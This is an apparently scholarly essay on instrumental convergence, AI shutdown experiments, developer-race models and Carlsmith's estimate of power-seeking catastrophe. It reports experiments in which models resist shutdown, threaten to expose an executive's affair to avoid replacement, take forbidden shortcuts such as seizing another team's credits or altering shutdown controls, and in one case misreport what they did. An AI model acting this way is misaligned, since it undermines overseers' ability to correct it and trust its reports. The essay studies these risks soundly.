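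The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more damaging objection to counting states in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 12 states and we treat each as a separate outcome, the probability of continuing falls to 3 ÷ 15, or 20 percent. Counting states would then imply that developers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A sophisticated agent would more plausibly regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to how it would treat shutdown too.

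### Tarsney's proof and its limits

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more general argument. An agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes, and it can value them in any way. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney then considers a "random agent" that maximizes expected utility. He assumes that we have no reason to expect it to favor one outcome over another, that we can't rule out any utility function, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first, because extra options never make it worse off and, for some goals, make it better off. If the larger set of lotteries extends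 the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might roughly do, the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1.

This argument applies to survival and doesn't require counting states. An agent that stays on can usually produce about the same future as being off by doing nothing, so staying on adds options without removing any. Dreamland doesn't affect the argument if the outcomes are events in the outside world, because counting sheep doesn't change those events. In the four-outcome example, suppose the agent could also bring about the shutdown outcome while running. It would then prefer to continue in three cases out of four and be indifferent in the fourth. If it flips a coin when indifferent, it continues 87.5 percent of the time.

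However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. His counterexample works for any number of outcomes from three up, and with four it looks like this:

- In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely.
- In position B, the agent can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, and the other three then have a probability of 1/6 each.

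| Agent | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that finds almost every outcome acceptable wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that finds almost none acceptable wants a better chance of the good one. The position that gives more useful power therefore depends on the kind of agent. If utilities are independent and uniform, an agent is equally likely to prefer either position.

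Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, avoids this problem. Both agents in the table would get an expected utility close to 1 from it, while neither A nor B offers that to both. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining such power. The thesis may predict relatively little in a world with many powerful agents, where nobody can get close to such power and trying is risky. Its usefulness therefore depends partly on whether one AI gets far ahead of everyone else, which we can't yet settle with takeoff models.

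### Does power help most goals?

Thorstad points out that Bostrom's definition combines two claims, and that the argument for catastrophe needs a third:

1. Power would make success more likely for most goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Some philosophers dispute even the claim that power helps most goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that this claim requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts standard decision theory and works out what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do. He finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later.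 He finds no bias toward the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

The bias against chance is the least obvious. Suppose one option leads to a certain outcome, and each of two others is a coin flip between two outcomes. The five outcomes are all different, with utilities drawn from the same bell curve. The certain outcome has a 37 percent chance of being the best option, and each coin flip has a 32 percent chance. A coin flip's value is the average of two utilities, so it is less often extremely good or bad than the value of a single outcome.

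This bias can work against power-seeking, because the results of ambitious plans are often hard to predict. In the four-outcome example with uniform utilities, the probability of continuing falls from 75 to 56 percent if an agent that continues gets the outcome it aims for only half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. Gallow wrote in an earlier draft that there are more plans that begin by gaining power, but that they also leave more to chance, and that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out".

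Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent would protect its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require this, contrary to Bostrom and Gallow. The case that an agent would try to survive and keep its options open is stronger than the case for the rest of the list, but it applies only when other things are equal.

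### From useful to pursued

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI with several goals might likewise pass up power that would help with one of them. Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values shows how it could easily have turned out. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, and although someone with those two values swapped is possible, his upbringing couldn't easily have produced that person. He also isn't more likely to commit a crime just because there are many others he could commit.

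In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the theory to account for training. They considered only reward functions that lead to the right behavior in training and assumed that an AI is equally likely to learn any of them. In a new situation, most of these functions may favor avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this treats training as having no effect on behavior in situations that didn't come up during training. By the same logic, an AI that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be at least as likely to steal an albino snake as to leave it alone. Current models generalize much better than that, though far from perfectly.

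Supporters of the thesis have several replies. Tarsney's concerns an agent that simply dislikes seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so on average agents still tend to seek power. This defends the theorem, but only under the assumption of ignorance that Thorstad rejects.

A better reply doesn't assume that goals are random. AI companies select systems that complete long tasks, and an AI would do badly at those tasks if it never secured the resources it needed or if it let anything interrupt it. This selection is a reason to expect even well-trained systems to pursue resources and continuity to some extent, but it doesn't show what they would sacrifice to get them.

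Developers can also deliberately train against the tendency. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes making shutdown the AI's goal, which amounts to giving shutdown a very large bonus. Such an AI has a reason to manipulate people into switching it off, a known difficulty that Goldstein thinks is not so serious. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents in small grid worlds to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, with no preference between short and long runs. The training worked, but Thorstad notes that such agents pass up coins they could have collected by running longer, a loss he calls a safety tax.

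The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proved that, under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent that prefers what would happen if it stayed on will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. If it prefers what would happen when it is off, it will press the button itself. Thorstad replies that a human request to shut down can change what the agent expects from staying on. Suppose an agent values its work at 10 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent, staying on is worth about 9. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 5 percent, staying on is worth about −40, and it should shut down. But this works only if the agent considers the catastrophe bad and takes people's warnings seriously, and the two sides disagree about whether it would.

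### How much power

Thorstad's third claim, that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, is about size. Suppose an agent rates outcomes from 0 to 100. Carrying on as it is gives it s. An attempt to take control gives it 100 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent subtracts c for the harm that any attempt would do to people. It makes the attempt if 100 times the chance of success, minus c, is greater than s, so

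break-even chance of success = (s + c) ÷ 100.

| Value of carrying on (s) | Weight on harm to people (c) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 30% |
| 30 | 50 | 80% |
| 90 | 0 | 90% |
| 90 | 20 | No chance is high enough |

The first two claims are true of all four agents in the table, since power would help each of them and each would accept extra computing power if someone offered it and it harmed nobody. But only one would try to take control at a 50 percent chance of success, while three would at 95 percent. Nobody has measured s or c for any AI, and neither follows from the power-seeking theorems.

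If an agent's goals and other prospects stay the same, a better chance of taking control never makes an attempt less attractive. Greater ability could therefore make a harmless AI dangerous without changing its values. But greater ability could also raise s by letting the AI achieve more without taking control, so even this directional claim holds only when other things are equal.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the idea that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. States seek power too, but they don't necessarily destroy their competitors, because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. An agent can also gain power without anyone else losing it. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would happily accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict requires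 agents that want different things and won't give way.

Those who expect catastrophic power-seeking usually argue that training will leave AI with badly wrong goals. Developers may reward something other than what they want. In Russell's example, an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumors to test drugs on them. An AI may also learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training. One agent was trained to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen, but argues that examples from very simple systems don't show that errors will be catastrophic in systems that understand human morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect people with tumors to speed up its research, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

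That exchange shows that the model could recognize the right answer. It takes an experiment to find out what the model would do when a forbidden action was the only way to finish a task.

Tarsney thinks the exact probability matters less than one might expect, since a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent AI seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a good reason to take precautions, but his theorems don't establish a 50 percent chance. Real AI systems don't get their goals at random, and the probability also depends on whether such a system would seek power when it was unlikely to succeed and had much to lose by failing.

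### Shutdown experiments

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, ran the best-known test. They gave 13 models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

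When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted its task, but only 2 percent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated why models resisted shutdown in Palisade's setup. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. It often suspected that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle. When they made clear that complying with shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting, and so did o3 and o4-mini. The models also always complied when asked to shut down only after finishing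 the problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behavior better than a survival drive, though they did not rule one out.

In the discussion under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one commenter objected that this is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. The theory requires only that an AI with a task notices that shutdown would get in the way, not that it values survival for its own sake. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow convergence, in which an AI avoids shutdown to finish its current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself whatever its instructions. He thought the experiment was no evidence for the general tendency.

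Both were right about the experiment, but they disagree about how dangerous narrow convergence is. It is manageable if developers can reliably put "always allow shutdown" ahead of every task. The commenter doubted that developers could do this for every harmful shortcut, because they would have to think of each one in advance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda agree that their clearer instructions are not a general solution.

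The results of an experiment by Anthropic (2025) are harder to explain by a conflict with an assigned task. In a fictional company, Claude and other models learned from emails that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and many of them threatened to expose the affair. Most models still did so when they had no explicit goal and the replacement supposedly had the same aims. Anthropic couldn't determine how much of this behaviour came from a desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the setup. The dramatic story may also have led the models to role-play.

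### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested AI agents in less dramatic scenarios. They used seven realistic computer jobs, such as dealing with a budget shortfall or submitting an analysis before a machine was retired. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits without approval or interfering with shutdown controls. They ran every job three times on each of ten models under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per condition. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 percent).

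| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with vague rules | 14 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and an existential framing | 3 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The two conditions that permit the shortcut give the cleanest evidence for the thesis, because they differ only in whether the shortcut helps. Agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, while telling agents that the task was critical had none. Agents usually tried the proper procedure before they took a shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

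This supports the directional claim that agents are more likely to do something when it helps with their task. It is much weaker evidence for a general drive toward power. Several of the shortcuts had little to do with survival or resources, and all of them served a task that a user had assigned. The shortcut broke no rule in two of the eight conditions.

The runs also show why an AI's own statements are a poor guide to what it does. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the controls that limit costs and shut down a job, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't take such mismatches as proof of deliberate deception, but the mismatches do make GPT-4o's answer about tumors less reassuring.

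A small follow-up tested two simple measures on the two Gemini models, where the problem was worst. When the official route was blocked, the agents took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an accepted way to report that they were stuck.

### Differences between models

Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did, and the other six models did so in at most 6.5 percent of their runs. The rates differed even though all ten models faced the same jobs and the shortcuts were equally useful to all of them.

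These differences are consistent with the claim that power helps most goals. When the official route was blocked and the budget was 500 credits short, the open model GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Taking the credits would have helped GPT-5.5 too, but it gave more weight to the rule against doing so. The claim doesn't explain why one model gives a rule more weight than another does. Training probably explains much of that difference, so developers can change how far an AI pursues useful but forbidden means.

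The differences do count against the stronger claim that any sufficiently capable AI will pursue such means, whatever its training. They also don't clearly support the idea that the tendency grows with ability. In Palisade's original setup, the most capable models resisted shutdown most, but GPT-5.5, one of the stronger models in the 2026 test, took no shortcuts. The tests differ too much to establish a trend in either direction, particularly since clear instructions had nearly eliminated resistance in GPT-5.

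The true rate of shortcuts could also be higher than the observed zero. If the runs were independent, zero in 168 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 2 percent. Each model had only 21 runs with the official route blocked, and zero in 21 is compatible with a rate of about 13 percent. Even at a rate of 0.1 percent, an AI that faced such a choice a million times would take the shortcut about a thousand times. Most of those cases would be trivial, but a low average rate would be little protection against the few that weren't. The agents might also have behaved well because they suspected a test, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such suspicion in only 11 runs.

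Comparing models is an indirect way to test a thesis about goals. Researchers could test it more directly by training many copies of one model toward different, harmless goals, then varying how much each copy could still achieve by continuing to run. The thesis predicts that copies with unrelated goals would resist shutdown more often when they had more to gain, even if no prompt had given them a task. If they resisted only when a prompt assigned an unfinished task, that would favor Rajamanoharan and Nanda's narrower explanation. Repeating the test with different amounts of training to accept shutdown would also give a first estimate of how large the bonus for shutting down has to be.

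## How competition between developers affects safety

Training can change how far an AI will go to gain power, but careful training and testing take time, and a company in a race may think it has none to spare. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the usual view, that competition "could encourage programmers to loosen restraints". This directional claim follows without any measurements if care slows a developer down and finishing first is an advantage. Economists and political scientists have studied this reasoning in formal models. Most of the models support the general claim, but changing one assumption reverses several related claims that seem just as obvious.

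### A toy race

Suppose n teams race to build a powerful AI, and each picks a speed x between 0 and 1. A team's chance of winning is its share of the total speed. If it wins, it causes a disaster with probability x. It scores 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 otherwise. The race is an illustration, and its percentages aren't estimates of any real risk.

If the other teams' speeds add up to S, a team expects

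payoff = x ÷ (x + S) × (1 − x).

Going faster raises the chance of winning but lowers the chance that the win is safe. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own speed,

x = (n − 1) ÷ (2n − 1).

The risk of disaster is also x, since one of the teams always wins. A team with no rivals wins at any speed, so it can go very slowly, and the risk is close to zero. The risk is 33 percent with two teams and 40 percent with three, and it approaches 50 percent as more teams join.

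Both teams in a two-team race would prefer that both go slower. If each ran at 10 percent, each would have a 45 percent chance of winning safely instead of 33 percent. But a team whose rival runs at 10 percent can raise its own chance to 54 percent by speeding up to 23 percent, and then the rival has a reason to speed up too.

So far, losing to a safe rival is as bad for a team as a disaster, which is extreme. If each of two teams values the other's safe win at v, the equilibrium becomes

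x = (1 − v) ÷ (3 − v).

The risk falls to 20 percent at v = 0.5 and to 5 percent at v = 0.9. The size of the risk depends heavily on how much the teams mind losing, but any increase in v lowers the risk.

### When competition makes developers more careful

In the toy race, winning depends only on speed. In a variant where customers prefer the safer product, a team with speed x has a chance of winning proportional to 1 − x, and a safe win is worth x because earlier products earn more. A monopolist then chooses a speed of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent risk. With two teams the risk falls to 40 percent, and with three to 37.5 percent.

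Competition lowers the risk here because the teams compete on safety. They will do so only if customers notice the danger and care about it. Customers probably would if an AI deleted their files, but they would probably care much less if it helped a stranger build a weapon, because each customer bears very little of that risk.

Competition can also lead companies to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release a possibly unsafe AI now or test it privately first. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, which can push both to release too early. But if the two systems are likely to have the same faults and private tests are imprecise, each company may prefer to wait and learn from the other's release. They may then hold back even when releasing immediately would earn them more in total.

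This result depends on a company being able to withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. Nobody could learn in this way from a disaster that killed everyone.

### The number of teams

Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, each team has an ability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If μ is large, ability mostly decides the race, and lowering s does little to improve a team's chance of winning. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe win, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster), so it corresponds to 1 − v in the toy race.

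Their formulas give these risks of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| Whose ability teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. But when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk by more than half. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

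*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more companies share a fixed pool, they put more of it into speed and the risk rises. This result applies to breaking up an industry, which leaves the pool fixed, whereas a newcomer that brings its own money and chips changes the pool's size.

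In the same model, the effect of limiting companies' computing power, a popular policy, depends on how many companies are competing. Giving each company more resources lowers the risk when there are few of them, because some of the extra goes to safety, but raises it above a critical number of companies. Companies in a market that crowded keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

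### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and his co-authors wrote in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other's abilities and their own. Their formulas support only part of this claim. Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's ability, including their own. But in the table, when every team knows every team's ability, the outcome is safer than when each knows only its own if μ is 1, and more dangerous if μ is 5.

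Whether public knowledge is safer also depends on how much luck affects who wins the race. In the older model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, called this a strong assumption and added luck, with a parameter m that sets how decisive a small lead is. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 2, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20.

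When teams know each other's abilities, those far apart feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, and those close together feel more. If a tiny lead decides the race, the added danger from close races outweighs the benefit of lopsided ones, so public knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains little even in a close race, and public knowledge is safer. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous option when m, which measures how much a lead rather than luck decides the race, rises above about 6.

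The missile race of the 1950s has been used to illustrate the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, and in 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, while it had 40. The example shows that a false belief about a rival can speed up a race. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the number of missiles a country builds doesn't show how carefully it built them.

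In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that raise the risk of a shared disaster as they advance, until both stop. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If each finds out slowly enough, neither may ever stop, because a company that stopped would fall behind long before its rival responded.

Faster news that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, though. In one example, each company thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If the example's rates are yearly, the companies can still stop together on a known date when news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. With a delay between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped has little downside and neither company stops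 without it. Below seven months, the rival would respond so quickly that each company does better by stopping first. The effects of a transparency rule for AI companies could therefore depend on whether it reveals their abilities or their decisions to stop, and on how quickly.

### When AI becomes easier to make safe

Suppose researchers in the two-team toy race find a way to cut the probability of disaster at speed x from x to θx, where θ is less than 1. This would lower the risk if speeds stayed the same, but going faster now adds less risk, so both teams speed up until θx is again 1/3. At θ = 0.5 they run at 0.67 instead of 0.33, and the risk is still 33 percent. They reach the maximum speed of 1 when θ is 1/3. The risk falls only when θ is below 1/3, for example to 20 percent at θ = 0.2.

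This is an extreme case of risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. The added risk fully offsets the safety gain because the chance of winning depends on each team's share of the total speed, so doubling both speeds leaves that chance unchanged. We can replace this share rule with a lead rule, under which a team's odds of beating its rival are e^(3 × its lead in speed). The risk without a breakthrough is again 33 percent. The table compares a breakthrough that cuts the probability of disaster by a fifth at every speed with one that subtracts 10 percentage points.

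| Breakthrough | Risk if speeds stay the same | Risk under the share rule | Risk under the lead rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the probability by a fifth | 27% | 33% | 47% |
| Subtracts 10 points | 23% | 27% | 33% |

Safety research can therefore lower the risk, leave it unchanged or raise it, even though the teams' aims stay the same. Under the lead rule, a given increase in speed is as valuable in a fast race as in a slow one, so the teams speed up more.

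Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes similar results from a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors. In this model, competition can erase the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough until companies reach a level of performance that is too costly to exceed. After that, safety improvements always reduce risk. Total risk can rise only if the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins, which Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice. Safety research therefore helps most when companies are careless, because they are already going as fast as they can.

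*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, also shows a rise in risk, using a model with a different structure. Two states choose between deploying a powerful technology now, deploying a weaker but safer version, and waiting until they understand it better. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Slightly above that threshold, the state that is behind can hold back. Reducing the danger of each attempt from just above the threshold to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall.

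Risk compensation doesn't require a rival. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the advantage of being ahead can be set to zero, which leaves each company with only the profit from its own progress. If both companies advance to the latest point at which they would stop, their formula implies these chances of disaster along the way:

| Danger at each level of technology | No advantage from being ahead | With an advantage |
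|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 78% |
| Halved | 39% | 83% |

Rivalry makes disaster much more likely at both levels of danger. But halving the danger raises the total risk, with or without rivalry, because companies then find it worthwhile to develop the technology much further.

### Leaders and laggards

A close race is the most dangerous kind in some models but not in others. It is the most dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues when abilities are public, because the leader can take precautions without losing only if it has a comfortable lead. Stafford and colleagues found that the effect of a closer race depends on the enmity between the developers and on how capable the laggard is. A laggard gives up if it has little chance of winning or doesn't much mind losing, but a capable one that badly wants to win may gamble on a technology it barely understands. In that case, catching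 up would reduce the overall risk, because the laggard could deploy an equally powerful version more safely.

The difference arises because a state that is behind in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can wait and learn, while each team in the older model makes a single choice and its ability never changes. An outside power that wanted to reduce the risk would therefore need to know how desperate and how capable the trailing state was before trying to narrow or widen the gap.

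### Which directions hold

The most robust directional prediction in these models is that enmity between developers makes races more dangerous. In the toy race and in the models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their co-authors, overall risk never rises when developers mind a rival's safe success less, regardless of how many developers there are or what they know about each other. Rivalry itself also increases risk in most of the models, but it may not when customers reward safety or when companies can learn from each other's mistakes. In the published models, more teams, more information, safer technology and a closer race can each increase risk in some cases and reduce it in others.

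Three published models vary the enmity between developers, but their agreement about its effect is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent models would be. Trager helped write two of them, and the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues includes Armstrong's as a special case. All three also assume that a disaster is at least as bad as losing, that making AI safer reduces its performance, and that developers judge their own risks correctly. A developer who wrongly thinks its AI is safe may cause a disaster without disliking its rivals, and better relations between companies would do little to prevent that.

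### Evidence from experiments and companies

Experiments can show whether people respond to a race as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

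Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. In exploratory analyses, players' odds of making an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high after their opponent had made one, and players who fell behind tended to take more risks. The evidence for the effect of falling behind is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of their two full regressions. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people less careful. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, unlike a shared disaster.

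A better test would vary the number of rivals, starting from none, and make everyone lose if anyone caused a disaster. Researchers could also make the unsafe option less dangerous partway through and measure how much of the reduction in risk players offset by choosing that option more often.

Evidence from real developers is limited. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit Fudenberg and Koh's case in which each company wants to stop only if its rival does, but a company risks little by saying it would stop under conditions that nobody expects to be met.

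Company records would be more informative. If racing reduces safety, companies should cut planned testing time more for products threatened by a rival's surprise release than for similar products that weren't threatened. To measure risk compensation, researchers would need to know which models a company held back as too dangerous, and whether it released them once it had better safeguards. If companies never hold models back, they are already moving as fast as the toy race allows, and better safety technology should reduce the risk directly. Sales data could show how many customers a company gains from a small lead, which would help determine whether publishing developers' abilities would ease or intensify the race.

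## Estimates of catastrophe and the decisions they are meant to guide

A race can make developers careless, and training can leave an AI with aims its makers didn't intend, but a catastrophe would probably take several such failures together. One way to estimate its probability is to assign a probability to each failure and multiply them. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for catastrophes that power-seeking AI might cause by 2070. He considered AI that makes plans, understands how power over people would help those plans succeed, and beats the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy.

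### Carlsmith's six premises

Each percentage in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The outer columns show what happens if every figure is ten points lower or higher, with the last one capped at 100.

| Premise | Ten points lower | Carlsmith's figure | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable to build by 2070 | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 70% | 80% | 90% |
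| It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **1.6%** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** |

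The highest result is about eight times the lowest, though few people could tell whether their confidence in a claim is 40 percent or 50 percent. Carlsmith's own tests with low and high inputs gave results from about 1 to 40 percent, and he wrote that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10 percent.

A ten-point change in a premise's probability affects the result most when that probability is low. Raising the third or fifth premise from 40 to 50 percent multiplies the result by 1.25, while raising the last one to 100 percent multiplies it by only 1.05. Rapid AI progress bears mainly on the first two premises, and certainty about both would raise Carlsmith's original estimate only to 9.9 percent. A much higher estimate would require more pessimism about controlling AI or about how people would respond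 to its failures. Fast progress may also be a reason for that pessimism, since it leaves less time to learn from smaller accidents.

Whatever the probabilities of the premises are, a safeguard that halves one of them without affecting the others also halves the probability of this kind of catastrophe. The chain of premises is therefore useful for planning even if nobody trusts the 5 percent estimate.

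### Correlated steps and other routes

Carlsmith warned that people may fail to imagine how they would revise their views if an argument's earlier premises turned out to be true. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of three safeguards fails with probability 80 percent if it is hard and 20 percent if it is easy. Each safeguard alone fails half the time, so a forecaster who treats the failures as independent would calculate a 12.5 percent chance that all three fail. The true chance is 26 percent, because one failure is evidence that AI is hard to control, and therefore that the others will fail too.

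The number of premises can also bias the result. Most people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so an argument with more steps tends to end with a lower probability. Ten premises at 90 percent each multiply to 35 percent. As a check, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He didn't think this removed the bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

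A more serious objection is that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. Someone might build dangerous AI out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this, treats his result as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, thinks the correction should be much larger. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but called that figure "much too low". As *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes, Carlsmith's catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together, while in Soares's account any one of several is enough.

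Carlsmith replied in advance that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and an argument with few premises can hide those requirements. He also said he would be a lot less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false. The same bias can work in the other direction, because whichever outcome a writer presents as a chain of requirements will tend to look unlikely. If survival requires six things to go right, each with an 80 percent chance, its probability is 26 percent.

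The two structures can be combined. Suppose every route to catastrophe requires some shared condition, such as AI whose aims conflict with ours, and that this condition has probability q. If it holds, there are n independent routes, each with probability p. Then

probability of catastrophe = q × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

The table sets p at 10 percent.

| Shared condition (q) | 1 route | 10 routes | 50 routes |
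|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 7% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 95% | 10% | 62% | 95% |

Adding routes always raises the total risk, but never above q. The structure also affects which precautions are worth taking. With ten routes and q at 50 percent, blocking one route lowers the risk from 33 to 31 percent, while halving q lowers it to 16 percent.

### Predicting the outcome without the path

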